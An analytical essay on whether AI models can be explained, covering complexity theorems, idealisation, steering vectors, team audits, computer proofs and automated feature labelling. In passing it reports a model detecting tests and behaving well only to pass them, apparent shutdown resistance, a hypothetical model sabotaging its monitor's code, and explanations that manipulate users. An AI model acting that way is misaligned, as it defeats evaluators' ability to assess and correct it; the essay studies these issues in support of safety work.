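A program can produce any answer by storing and printing it, so an answer's complexity can exceed its length only by a constant. For a single question, the theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, and a person who can read a chatbot's reply can read that much. The constant also weakens the result. Suzuki and Wang give no value for it, but if the decoding program took a few thousand bits, the theorem would require no explanation for the 1,000-bit answer.

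Suzuki and Wang do not discuss this ceiling, but they address a related worry, that surprise alone might account for all the complexity. This happens when the answers are random. If coin flips decide a 1,000-bit answer, its complexity is about 1,000 bits, but even a perfect model's surprise is also about 1,000 bits, and one line can explain that model. Long explanations become necessary only when the question determines the answer and no short program can compute the answer from the question. To show that this can happen, Suzuki and Wang construct a case with one question and one fixed answer that has no pattern. They can make the necessary explanation as long as they like, but only by making the answer longer too. Suzuki and Wang mention elsewhere that real language models usually have a maximum answer length.

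The theorem becomes much stronger when many questions are combined into one input. Suzuki and Wang's definition of an AI system allows this, since the input can be a list of questions and the output a list of answers. Suppose a model has memorised a directory of a million names, each with a random ten-digit phone number. One number carries 33.2 bits, so for a single name the theorem sets a minimum explanation length of at most five characters. For the whole list, the complexity is about 33.2 million bits. If the model answers each question separately and gives each correct number a probability of 99%, the surprises add up to only about 14,500 bits, and a completely faithful explanation has to supply nearly all the rest. That takes about 4.7 million characters, or about three days of reading without a break. A constant of a few thousand bits is negligible at this size.

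So the theorem supports Hendrycks and Hiscott on explanations of a whole model, if the model has stored a lot of information that no short program could produce, but not the claim that a single decision has no short, faithful explanation. Its definition of an explanation is also odd for single decisions, because under it "The model will almost certainly answer 020 7946 0018" could be a completely faithful explanation of the answer for one name, although it gives no reason.

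Suzuki and Wang partly answer this by noting that the theorem still applies if the output includes the model's internal states, so it covers explanations of how the model reached its answer. This makes the ceiling much higher. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations each, at 16 bits per activation, the record for a single word is about 2.1 million bits long. If the activations had no pattern, a fully faithful explanation of that one step would need about 300,000 characters. But interpretability researchers don't want an explanation that reproduces every activation exactly. They hope that a few features account for most of what the activations do, and the theorem cannot show whether that hope is reasonable.

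The theorem also cannot show that the world is complex in the required sense. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Suzuki and Wang see little hope of estimating it for a realistic environment. They acknowledge that the problem would disappear if somebody wrote a short program that answered as well as a large model. They think nobody will, because programs could not generate text well until large language models arrived. This is essentially Hinton's argument about pedestrians applied to language, so the theorem relies on his argument.

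### What a small error can save

Complete faithfulness is a very strict standard. Developers often round a model's parameters from 16 bits to 8 to save memory. The smaller copy usually behaves almost identically, but it would fail this standard as an explanation of the original because its probabilities differ slightly. Suzuki and Wang leave less faithful explanations to future work. They recommend that researchers explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application, and that regulators assume every explanation is incomplete.

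The inequality does constrain some approximate explanations, because an explanation precise enough to give probabilities defines its own model, to which the inequality also applies. Somebody who cut the explanation of the directory to half its length would know only half the numbers and would have to accept about 16.6 million bits of surprise. Every part of the directory's explanation is equally valuable, whereas a small part of the explanation of a more structured model might remove most of the surprise.

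Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines an explanation as a function that imitates the model's outputs and that people can interpret, and measures its complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. The smallest error that any explanation can achieve never rises as the allowed complexity increases, but it stays above zero until the explanation is as complex as the model. A simpler function can't match the model on every input, because its program would then also compute the model and would be shorter than the model's shortest program.

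That result proves that some error exists, but not how large it is. Suppose a model answers yes or no to a million possible inputs. A 500-bit rule gives the model's answer in 999,000 cases, and the other 1,000 have no pattern. Specifying which 1,000 inputs are the exceptions takes about 11,400 bits, so the complete description is about 11,900 bits long. The rule makes up only 4% of that description but predicts 99.9% of the answers. In this example, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that most of the model's complexity comes from unusual cases.

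Rao measures both average and worst-case error. The average error here is 0.1% if all the inputs are equally common, but the worst-case error is as large as it can be, since for some inputs the rule gives the opposite of the model's answer. Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. An average error of 0.1% would be negligible in film recommendations, but it could be disastrous in a car that has to recognise pedestrians.

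Hendrycks and Hiscott in effect want safety researchers to judge explanations by their worst-case error. This makes sense if an attacker is looking for the exceptions, because their rarity in ordinary use then gives no protection. But not every exception is dangerous. If ten of the 1,000 are dangerous, identifying each takes about 20 bits, and a description of about 700 bits, shorter than many emails, covers the rule and all ten. The difficulty is finding the ten, because someone with no clue where to look may have to check a large part of the million inputs. A faster computer might help with that search, but a better memory would not.

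A short explanation can also discourage people from looking for exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who wrote that explaining leads learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. They describe two cases in which language-model researchers found an appealing pattern and then exceptions to it. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a clear pattern. With a different collection, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and identified a group of neurons that seemed to carry out a particular task. When the format of the task changed slightly, these neurons performed worse, so other parts of the model were probably involved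 too.

Both cases show that an explanation can fit the examples researchers start with and fail on others, but not that every short explanation does. The BERT researchers found the problem with an easy test, trying a second set of sentences, and a better method might have produced an explanation that passed it.

Rao also shows that the complexity of an explanation with a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs for smooth functions, whose outputs cannot change faster than a certain rate as their inputs change. For example, recording a function at ten points along each input takes 100 values for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. This growth must apply to the hardest smooth functions, though, because a constant function is also smooth and can be explained in one line. Rao shows that random functions have no explanation that is both accurate and much simpler than the function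 itself. A trained model is neither constant nor random, so these results leave open how accurate a short explanation of it could be.

### Long and easy, short and hard

The argument so far has used an explanation's length as a measure of its difficulty. Suzuki and Wang anticipate the objection that some long texts, such as "01" repeated a million times, are easy to understand. They reply that a text this regular has a very short equivalent, like a program with one loop, so a theorem that rules out short explanations also rules out long, regular ones.

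The reply fails for the phone directory. Its numbers are random, so it can't be shortened without losing information. Yet like Olah's database, it is easy to understand once a reader knows the layout. A limit on how much a person can read or memorise is a serious obstacle only when they have to take in the whole explanation.

The directory is easy to use because each entry makes sense without the others. A table of decisions based on 12 features, each present or absent, is harder to understand if the decisions follow no pattern. A complete table covers 4,096 combinations and takes 4,096 bits, about as much as 123 ten-digit phone numbers, and either would fit on a page. A reader could look up any decision but could not give a reason for it, and could predict the effect of changing one feature only by looking up another row. Relating 12 variables at once is far beyond the limit of about four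 that Halford and his colleagues found, a difficulty that the table's length does not measure.

A short explanation can also be hard to use, because working out what it predicts may take many steps. One simple rule is to halve a whole number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and then repeat. A child can follow the rule, but nobody has proved where it leads for every starting number. From 26 it reaches 1 in ten steps, whereas from 27 it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps. The obvious way to find this out is to do the arithmetic. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, similarly argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex system such as an advanced AI will do in an environment may be to run it there, even for someone with detailed data on its insides. The essay allows that coarser models of the system have a realistic chance of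 making reliable predictions. Suzuki and Wang also acknowledge that their theorem counts only a program's length, not its running time. They suggest that a limit based on running time could be worth studying, because large models use the same parameters many times.

If length alone is not the problem, a person might understand a model by consulting a long explanation in pieces. Rao's results give this some support, because an explanation that covers only one region of inputs can be much simpler than one that covers all inputs and still be accurate within that region. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined quantity. If so, researchers could compare incomplete explanations by how well they fit instead of rejecting them all as imperfect.

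Understanding each piece may not be enough to understand the whole, however. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticise explainable AI for a divide-and-conquer strategy that does not show how trained systems work as a whole, which they believe safety requires. Their remedy, the opposite of Hendrycks and Hiscott's, is more mechanistic interpretability, using coordinated methods borrowed from the life sciences to find out how a model's parts are organised. Claude's two separate mechanisms for the colour of bananas show why this organisation matters. A reader could look up and understand each one without noticing that they can conflict.

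## The view that partial understanding is enough

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should study AI models from the top down, and they think safety research can make progress without a full mechanistic account. They support this with examples from biology, psychology and weather forecasting. Forecasters make useful predictions from a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and humidity, without following the molecules in the atmosphere.

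The comparison with weather makes language models look easier to summarize than they are. Pressure can summarize a vast number of molecules because the molecules are nearly alike and their separate motions average out. A language model's features differ from one another, and averaging the feature for Texas with one for commas would produce nothing useful. A cell is a closer match, because its parts also do different jobs. Biologists nevertheless explain cells with diagrams that omit most of the molecules and draw the rest as simple shapes, and students learn real biology from these diagrams.

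### When a false model gives understanding

Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealisation. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin calls the good ones "felicitous falsehoods". One example is the ideal gas, an imaginary gas whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Elgin argues that the model still gives understanding because it draws attention to something it shares with real gases, and because the differences are negligible for the purpose at hand.

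The differences are negligible only under some conditions. At room temperature and normal pressure, the ideal gas law describes carbon dioxide to within about 1%. But at 20 °C, the gas turns to liquid when compressed to a little under 60 times atmospheric pressure. The law cannot predict this, because liquids form through attraction between molecules, which the law leaves out.

Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that the right simplification also depends on the question. Scientists look for causal patterns, and to show one pattern they usually have to neglect others. An engineer can treat the air in a tyre as an ideal gas, but that simplification wouldn't help her explain a refrigerator. A refrigerator works by turning a gas into a liquid and back, and an ideal gas never becomes a liquid.

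The main weakness in the analogy with science is that a researcher who describes a neural network by a handful of features rarely knows what the description omits. Chemists know that the ideal gas law omits attraction between molecules, so they know when to distrust it.

A simplified account can also mislead by replacing the model's concepts with the explainer's. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) illustrate the risk in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* with an imaginary clinic that scores patients with chest pain. An abnormal heart trace adds one point, and so does a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Being over 65 adds half a point, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts one. Patients who score two or more see a specialist the same day. A nurse can consider the four factors together and say exactly which change would reverse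 the decision.

The clinic then adds a chatbot, which cites the same factors as its reasons. But when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. The factors are a good summary of how the staff think about chest pain, but they may have little to do with how the chatbot reached its recommendation. If so, a doctor who relied on them would predict its behaviour badly.

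### Explanations that fall behind

Some researchers expect the gap between models and explanations to keep growing but don't regard it as a disaster. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, starts from the finding that explanations with too much information overwhelm people. This limits how large a useful explanation can be, so explanations have to leave out more as models grow. Sarkar concludes that explanation is probably in a race with model complexity and may never win it.

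He thinks this matters less than it seems, because people already manage with very short explanations of one another. For example, a boy who has eaten his brother's share of dessert might explain that his brother stole a sausage from him first. His mother wants to know why he didn't leave the dessert alone, and this tells her without any account of his neurons.

Such answers can be short because the listener can fill in the rest from experience. The mother knows from her own life what resentment is and can guess what else a resentful child might do. People have much less experience to draw on with a language model. Few users would guess, for instance, that Claude has two separate mechanisms for the colour of bananas.

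Sarkar also points out that people benefit from models before anyone can explain them, and even from models that are wrong. He separates incomplete models, which leave something out, from incorrect ones, which assume things that don't exist or deny things that do. For centuries astronomers accurately predicted the positions of the planets using epicycles, small circles carried around the Earth on larger ones, although the planets don't orbit the Earth. But in the standard version Venus never passes behind the Sun, so the model couldn't explain why Venus sometimes looked nearly full when Galileo observed it through a telescope in 1610.

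Sarkar's case is most convincing where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. He describes someone who writes a small program to correct spelling in a document. It mishandles technical terms, but she doesn't mind, because she can check those herself. She has a good idea of where the errors will be, which the user of a large model usually lacks. Sarkar agrees that explanation is important where errors are serious, and he expects companies to use the same general models for trivial and risky work alike. He also warns that a very capable model might learn to give explanations that manipulate its users. His argument shows that people can use systems they don't understand, but not that they can do so safely.

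### One direction for one property

Representation engineering is a family of methods that find a high-level property, such as honesty or harmlessness, in a model's activations and read or change it there. Researchers can do this without tracing how the model computes the property or what every later layer does with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, credits the term to Zou and colleagues (2023) and contrasts the approach with bottom-up work on neurons and circuits.

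Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model treats a conversation as a test. An invented model with only three activations at the chosen layer is enough to show the method:

1. She writes two prompts that match as closely as possible, except that one describes a test and the other describes ordinary use.
2. She runs the model on both and records the activations at the same layer. The test prompt gives (5, 1, 2) and the ordinary prompt gives (1, 1, 5).
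3. She subtracts the second set from the first, which leaves (4, 0, −3). This arrow has length 5, so she divides by 5 to get a direction of length 1, which is (0.8, 0, −0.6).
4. To read the property in any new activations, she multiplies each one by the matching component of the direction and adds the results. The test prompt reads 2.8 and the ordinary prompt reads −2.2. A new prompt with activations (6, 2, 3) reads 3.0, so the model seems to treat it as a test.
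5. To change the property, she subtracts 5 times the direction from the new activations. They become (2, 2, 6), which reads −2.0, close to the ordinary prompt. The model then continues its computation from the altered numbers.

Researchers call the arrow in the last step a steering vector. In a real model it has thousands of components, but a computer handles those. The researcher has to keep in mind only the property, the reading and the amount to subtract, which is well within the limits of working memory. She has in effect made a chunk without learning its contents. If her two prompts also differed in politeness, the direction would mix politeness with testing, and she could not tell this from the arithmetic. Averaging over many matched pairs reduces such accidental differences.

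Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest and more resistant to attacks. They defend working at the high level by noting that models often keep most of their overall behaviour even after researchers remove entire layers. They infer that researchers learn less from single components than from how the components are organised. The evidence shows that typical behaviour seldom depends on any one layer. However, a rare behaviour could still depend on a few components, and a study of overall behaviour would probably miss it.

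### Judging a method by what it does

Neel Nanda's team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in 2025, reported that Nanda now thought this most ambitious vision was probably dead. In December 2025, the team set out its alternative in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Under the new approach, researchers start with a long-term goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. They then choose a "proxy task", which they can measure on a current model to show progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and use complicated ones only if the simple ones fail. Nanda's team had followed this order when it found that Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown was confusion about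 its instructions.

The team adopted the approach partly because of its own experience with sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it worked on making the features these networks find reproduce the original activations more closely. The error shrank, but the researchers could not say how much that mattered. They learned more from testing the practical prediction that detectors built from these features would work better than ordinary detectors on unfamiliar data, which proved mostly wrong.

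The team also suggests why partial understanding can work. It suspects that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It thinks interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the heuristics. The team is willing to ignore these heuristics or just limit the harm they could do. Hendrycks and Hiscott also expect a long tail of special cases, but they consider it essential to safety.

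The team's leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, yet it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing.

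This is good evidence that a small amount of understanding can correct a serious mistake, since a developer who trusted the 0% would have been wrong about the model. The 8% is harder to interpret. Subtracting the vector only partly removed the model's awareness, so the rate without any awareness might be higher. The vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad actions instead of revealing them. Google DeepMind's researchers raise this possibility but doubt that it happened. They also ask whether the vector might represent awareness of fiction instead. This is the problem Pafla and colleagues describe, because the people who wrote the prompts chose the label "evaluation awareness".

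Partial findings have also been useful outside safety. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), an essay by the linguist Christopher Potts, gives the example of induction heads, the components that complete repeated phrases such as "Zelda Marsh". Their discovery helped researchers design better versions of another type of language model. The researchers needed to understand only one small circuit to do this.

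### Faults that nobody is looking for

In all these cases, somebody already knew what to look for. Anthropic's researchers could write a pair of prompts about tests because they suspected that the model recognised tests. Choosing which parts of a model to examine requires some idea of where the danger is, and the most serious fault may be in a part that nobody chose to examine.

In the three-activation example, the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6) gives no weight to the second activation. If that activation rose from 2 to 9 because the model had started on something dangerous, the reading would still be 3.0. A reading changes only when the activations change along its direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all possible changes are nearly perpendicular to any one direction, so a researcher with a dozen well-chosen directions would still be monitoring very little of the space.

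Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, also argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers who understand why a method works can better predict which changes would break it. Someone who repairs software by switching settings until it works can't tell when it will break again. Similarly, a method for controlling AI that works for unknown reasons could fail on the next model without warning. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge every method by its score on a task, they will keep the methods that score well, whether or not those methods helped anyone understand the model.

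Nanda's team has an answer to part of this. It agrees that steering vectors and similar tools suit concepts the researcher already has in mind, and it uses sparse autoencoders to find unexpected ones. Researchers have used these to find, for example, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. A companion post from Google DeepMind recommends comparing a model before and after a stage of training, so that researchers can focus on what changed. The team has also used language models to search the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour, and found some that nobody had specified in advance.

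Searches like these make surprises more likely to be found, but they cannot show that none remain. The team accepts this and chooses aims that don't require such proof. Suppose a model has inserted a security flaw into the code that monitors it. Investigators need to know whether the model was scheming or confused, because the two call for very different responses. They can look for evidence about that one act without explaining the rest of the model. This reply is sound for faults that have already been seen, but it is much less helpful to a developer deciding whether to release a model that has so far behaved well.

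Gao's programme may not be able to provide that assurance either. A reader who replied to his essay argued that no human can hold all the detail of an AI system in mind. A person who wanted to answer even one question with certainty would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could overturn the answer. Gao acknowledges that full understanding might be impossible. As evidence of progress, he reports that his team has found circuits with about half a dozen parts, many of them simple enough to understand in a day. However, the team found them in models it had trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. For the most capable models, the practical choice at present is between kinds of partial understanding.

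The companion post presents interpretability as one safeguard among several, valuable because its weaknesses differ from those of the others. If three safeguards each missed one fault in ten and their failures were independent, all three would miss only one fault in a thousand. But the failures are not independent if each safeguard works only against faults that its designers thought of, because all three will then miss a danger that nobody has imagined.

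## The view that teams and machines can hold what one person cannot

No engineer could design an airliner alone, so teams do it. Similarly, several people might hold the detail of an AI system between them, or leave most of it to machines, even if the reader who told Gao that no human can hold it all is right. How far this helps depends on what understanding a group has when each member understands only a part of the system.

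### Knowledge that no single person has

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with beliefs he held without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He had good reason to think that other people had the evidence. He argued that such a belief is rational even if the believer could never understand the evidence, because otherwise much of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational.

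Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, who measured the behaviour of short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the right kind. One of the authors, William Bugg, told Hardwig that many of his co-authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. None of them could have revised the theory if the result had required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

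Hardwig reduces this kind of dependence to a chain of five people. An invented audit of an AI model can follow the same pattern:

- Ana has shown that a feature F is active exactly when a prompt looks like a test.
- Ben has shown that a feature G makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests.
- Carla has shown that G is active exactly when F is. She trusts Ana's result, so she concludes that G is active exactly when a prompt looks like a test.
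- Dev trusts Ben and Carla, and concludes that the model refuses harmful requests more often when a prompt looks like a test.
- Eve, who decides whether to release the model, trusts Dev.

Nobody in this chain has to relate more than three statements, and the chain could be much longer. But it isn't obvious who knows the conclusion. Hardwig suggests that Dev and Eve may know it "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or that no individual knows it and only the five of them together do.

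Both answers are about knowledge, but understanding is harder to pass on. The philosophical paper *Do we deserve credit for everything we understand* accepts that knowledge allows a division of labour, because one person can be justified in a belief when somebody else has the evidence. Hardwig himself noticed that if an eminent physicist told him that a quark is a fundamental particle, he could check the physicist's credentials but would still not know what a quark was.

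Suppose the developer retrains the model, and F starts to respond to questions about school exams as well. Ana notices the change in F but doesn't know that refusals depend on it, and Eve, who cares about refusals, has never heard of F. The team can work out the consequence only if Ana's news reaches Carla and then Dev. The five auditors can answer questions about the parts, but none of them would see this problem unprompted. They can answer questions about the whole only if somebody thinks to ask and the right people talk to each other.

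The chain also works only because the model's computation splits into small steps. Adding people lets a team follow more steps, but it doesn't help with a step too large for one person to take in. Suppose 12 features jointly determine an answer and each person can consider four at a time. A team could assign each of the 495 possible sets of four to a different person, and still nobody would have studied an effect that depends on five features.

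Even where the work divides well, the total amount is large. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that having 1,000 people systematically audit networks did not seem entirely crazy if the stakes were high, and he pointed to the number of people who already work on internet security. An experienced researcher needs one to two hours to annotate an attribution graph, which maps the influences behind one predicted word. At 2,000 working hours a year each, 1,000 people could annotate one to two million graphs a year. With one graph per word, that would cover only 2,000 to 4,000 answers of 500 words each.

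### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about whether people can know something when a machine has done most of the reasoning. The argument began with the four-colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps needed five colours, and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list. They then used a computer to show, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could not be the smallest, so no such map exists. Alfred Kempe had tried a similar proof in 1879 and thought four cases were enough. Appel and Haken needed 1,834, and their computer ran for more than a month.

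*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 objection to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians traditionally expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that it works. Nobody could check the four-colour calculations by hand in a lifetime, so belief in the theorem rests partly on trust in a computer. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem people knew from something like an experiment. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with how people check it. A good mathematician's proof does not become a different kind of thing because Teller cannot follow it, and he thought the same was true of a computer's proof that nobody can follow.

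Attitudes to the proof also varied with age. Appel recalled that when Haken's son presented it at Berkeley, listeners over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 could not believe a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations.

Tymoczko shifted between two senses of "surveyable", which Secco and Pereira separate using a distinction from Bassler (2006). A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check every step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is not locally surveyable, but a mathematician can survey it globally because its strategy fits in a paragraph. The five auditors are in the opposite position, since each step has been checked by at least one of them but none of them grasps the overall argument.

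A mathematician relying on Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem is in a much better position than somebody deciding whether to release an AI model. A person could hold the proof's strategy in mind and leave thousands of cases to a computer, because Appel and Haken had also proved that their list of cases was complete. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model, so an auditor who has checked 1,834 possible faults cannot know whether there is another.

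In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey ask what changes when the machine is a neural network. They follow the philosopher Tyler Burge, who compared Appel and Haken's computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a result yesterday can rely on it today without testing her memory. Appel and Haken could rely on their program in a similar way because it did what they would have done, and they could say which case it was considering at any moment.

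Suppose instead that a trained network had sorted thousands of maps by whether four colours were enough, and had never made a mistake. If it approved all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases, mathematicians would have strong grounds to believe the theorem. Duede and Davey argue that mathematicians still would not have mathematical knowledge of it, because they would have only the network's track record and no reasoning. They propose having the network write out a proof, which a separate program, a proof checker, would test one step at a time using ordinary rules of inference. If people understand the checker, they can know the result even when the network is opaque and the proof is far too long to read.

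People then have to trust both the checker and the statement it checks. In 2000, Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, and his colleagues verified part of the code for a later version of the four-colour proof, but then had to ask whether the statement they had checked correctly specified what the code was supposed to do. They saw no way to settle this except to formalise the entire proof, which took until 2005.

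### A theorem nobody has read

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The result is that a smooth outside force can make a solution break down in finite time. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the episode, reports that the proof runs to 166 pages and that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has read them all. People presumably still could, but the essay's greater concern is later proofs that no one could understand in a lifetime.

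Mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that a machine has verified but no human can read. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) calls such a proof a dead end because it conveys only one bit of information, whether it has been verified. It does not fit the mathematician Yuri Manin's description of a good proof as one that "makes us wiser". *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) accepts that people may learn new methods from some machine proofs, but expects certified proofs to accumulate much faster than people come to understand them. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

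The complaint about the single bit is weaker for safety than for mathematics. A mathematician wants to know why a theorem is true, partly to prove the next one, but a developer might be content with one reliable bit, such as whether a model will ever help a user to build a weapon. The harder problem, which Gonthier also met, is recognising whether a formal statement means what people intended. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) argues that people still have to do this themselves. This is difficult even for fluids, where the equations are nearly 200 years old, and it is harder for safety because nobody has an agreed formal definition of helping or deceiving.

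### Machines that label the parts

Interpretability researchers now use machines mostly to have one AI model describe the parts of another, which is a less ambitious task than proof.

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). One language model reads passages in which a neuron was active and proposes a description. A second model receives only the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activity, usually by correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesswork.

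Suppose the proposed description is "bodies of water", and the results for five words are as follows:

| | river | bank | table | stream | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real activity** | 9 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **Predicted activity** | 10 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.94, so the description looks excellent. Adding the word "overdraft", for which the predicted activity is 0 but the real activity is 7, lowers the correlation to 0.75 and shows that the neuron responds to both kinds of bank. The score therefore depends heavily on which text the researchers choose, just as the BERT researchers' description depended on which sentences they collected.

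Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of this type in GPT-2, a much older model. A little over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. Superposition probably explains some of the low scores. Researchers now apply the method mostly to features from sparse autoencoders and similar tools.

A list of labelled features is still too long to think about, so somebody has to group them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to do this for graphs of Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter Google model. GPT-5 mini wrote a description of each feature based on five passages that activated the feature and the words the feature made Gemma more or less likely to produce. It then sorted the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, assigned the rest in batches of 50, and finally merged duplicates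 and dropped irrelevant groups. A graph of about 80 features cost 3 to 6 cents and one of about 585 features cost 61 cents, whereas a researcher needs one to two hours per graph.

To find out whether the groups made sense, Patel and colleagues compared them with groups people had made for 15 graphs. They used two tests, with a language model as the judge. In the feature test, the judge read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the text test, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated a member of the group.

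| Groups made by | Features grouped | Number of groups | Features per group | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Chance | – | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The last row comes from random groups of features. GPT-5 mini's groups were at least as coherent as people's by these tests. However, the 93.4% may overstate how coherent its groups are, because the wrong options in each test came from features that the annotator had left ungrouped. Once GPT-5 mini has grouped everything relevant, the leftovers are probably easy to rule out.

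When GPT-5 mini annotated whole graphs, it grouped about six times as many features as people did but made only one or two more groups, because the extra features went into existing groups. This is chunking done by a machine for the reader, and it keeps the graph to around eight units. Eight is still more than most people can relate at once, and a group of 26 features hides far more detail than a group of five.

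Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 questions that each require a known intermediate fact, as the model needs Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. GPT-5 mini found a group of features for that fact in 97 of them. It missed the relevant features in two of the others, and the third had none. When the researchers switched these groups off in Gemma, the correct answer generally became less likely, and when they doubled the groups' activity, it became more likely. This is better evidence than the judge's scores because it comes from Gemma's behaviour rather than another model's ratings. On arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. The pipeline also ignored how the features influenced one another, although showing this is the main purpose of a graph.

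Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026), group features by fixed rules. They write a small set of extra prompts, each aimed at a concept that may be involved, and record how every feature responds. A feature that consistently peaks at "Dallas" goes into the Dallas group. One that peaks at "is", just before the model names a capital, goes into a group for producing capitals. They tested the groups with 45,596 interventions in four areas of factual knowledge, swapping one entity for another. In all four, the groups steered the model as expected from their labels.

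A person who doubts a label assigned by rules can look up exactly why the feature received it. This is harder with GPT-5 mini's groupings, because the reasons for them are themselves inside a neural network. The drawback of rules is that somebody has to choose the concepts to probe, as Wu and colleagues had to choose "cheese".

### Explanations written for a checker

Labels are for people to read. Some researchers would rather have explanations that a computer can check, so that their length matters less.

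In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small one-layer language models to pick the largest number in a short list, then tried to prove that the models reached at least a stated accuracy. The crudest proof is to run the model on every possible list. With four numbers, each between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. A researcher who knows how the model works can shorten the proof. If the model gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whichever gets the most weight, much of the proof can consist of comparing numbers two at a time, and there are only 4,096 ordered pairs.

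Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave guarantees closer to the true accuracy. Proof length is therefore a rough measure of how much somebody has understood. A reader also has little to keep in mind, needing only the guarantee and the confidence that a checker has approved it.

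The main obstacle was noise. A trained model never follows its mechanism exactly, and the small deviations have no pattern that a short proof could use. The proof therefore has to cover the worst case, in which all the deviations add up, so the guarantee weakens at each step. This was already a problem in a model with one layer, and the largest language models have dozens of layers.

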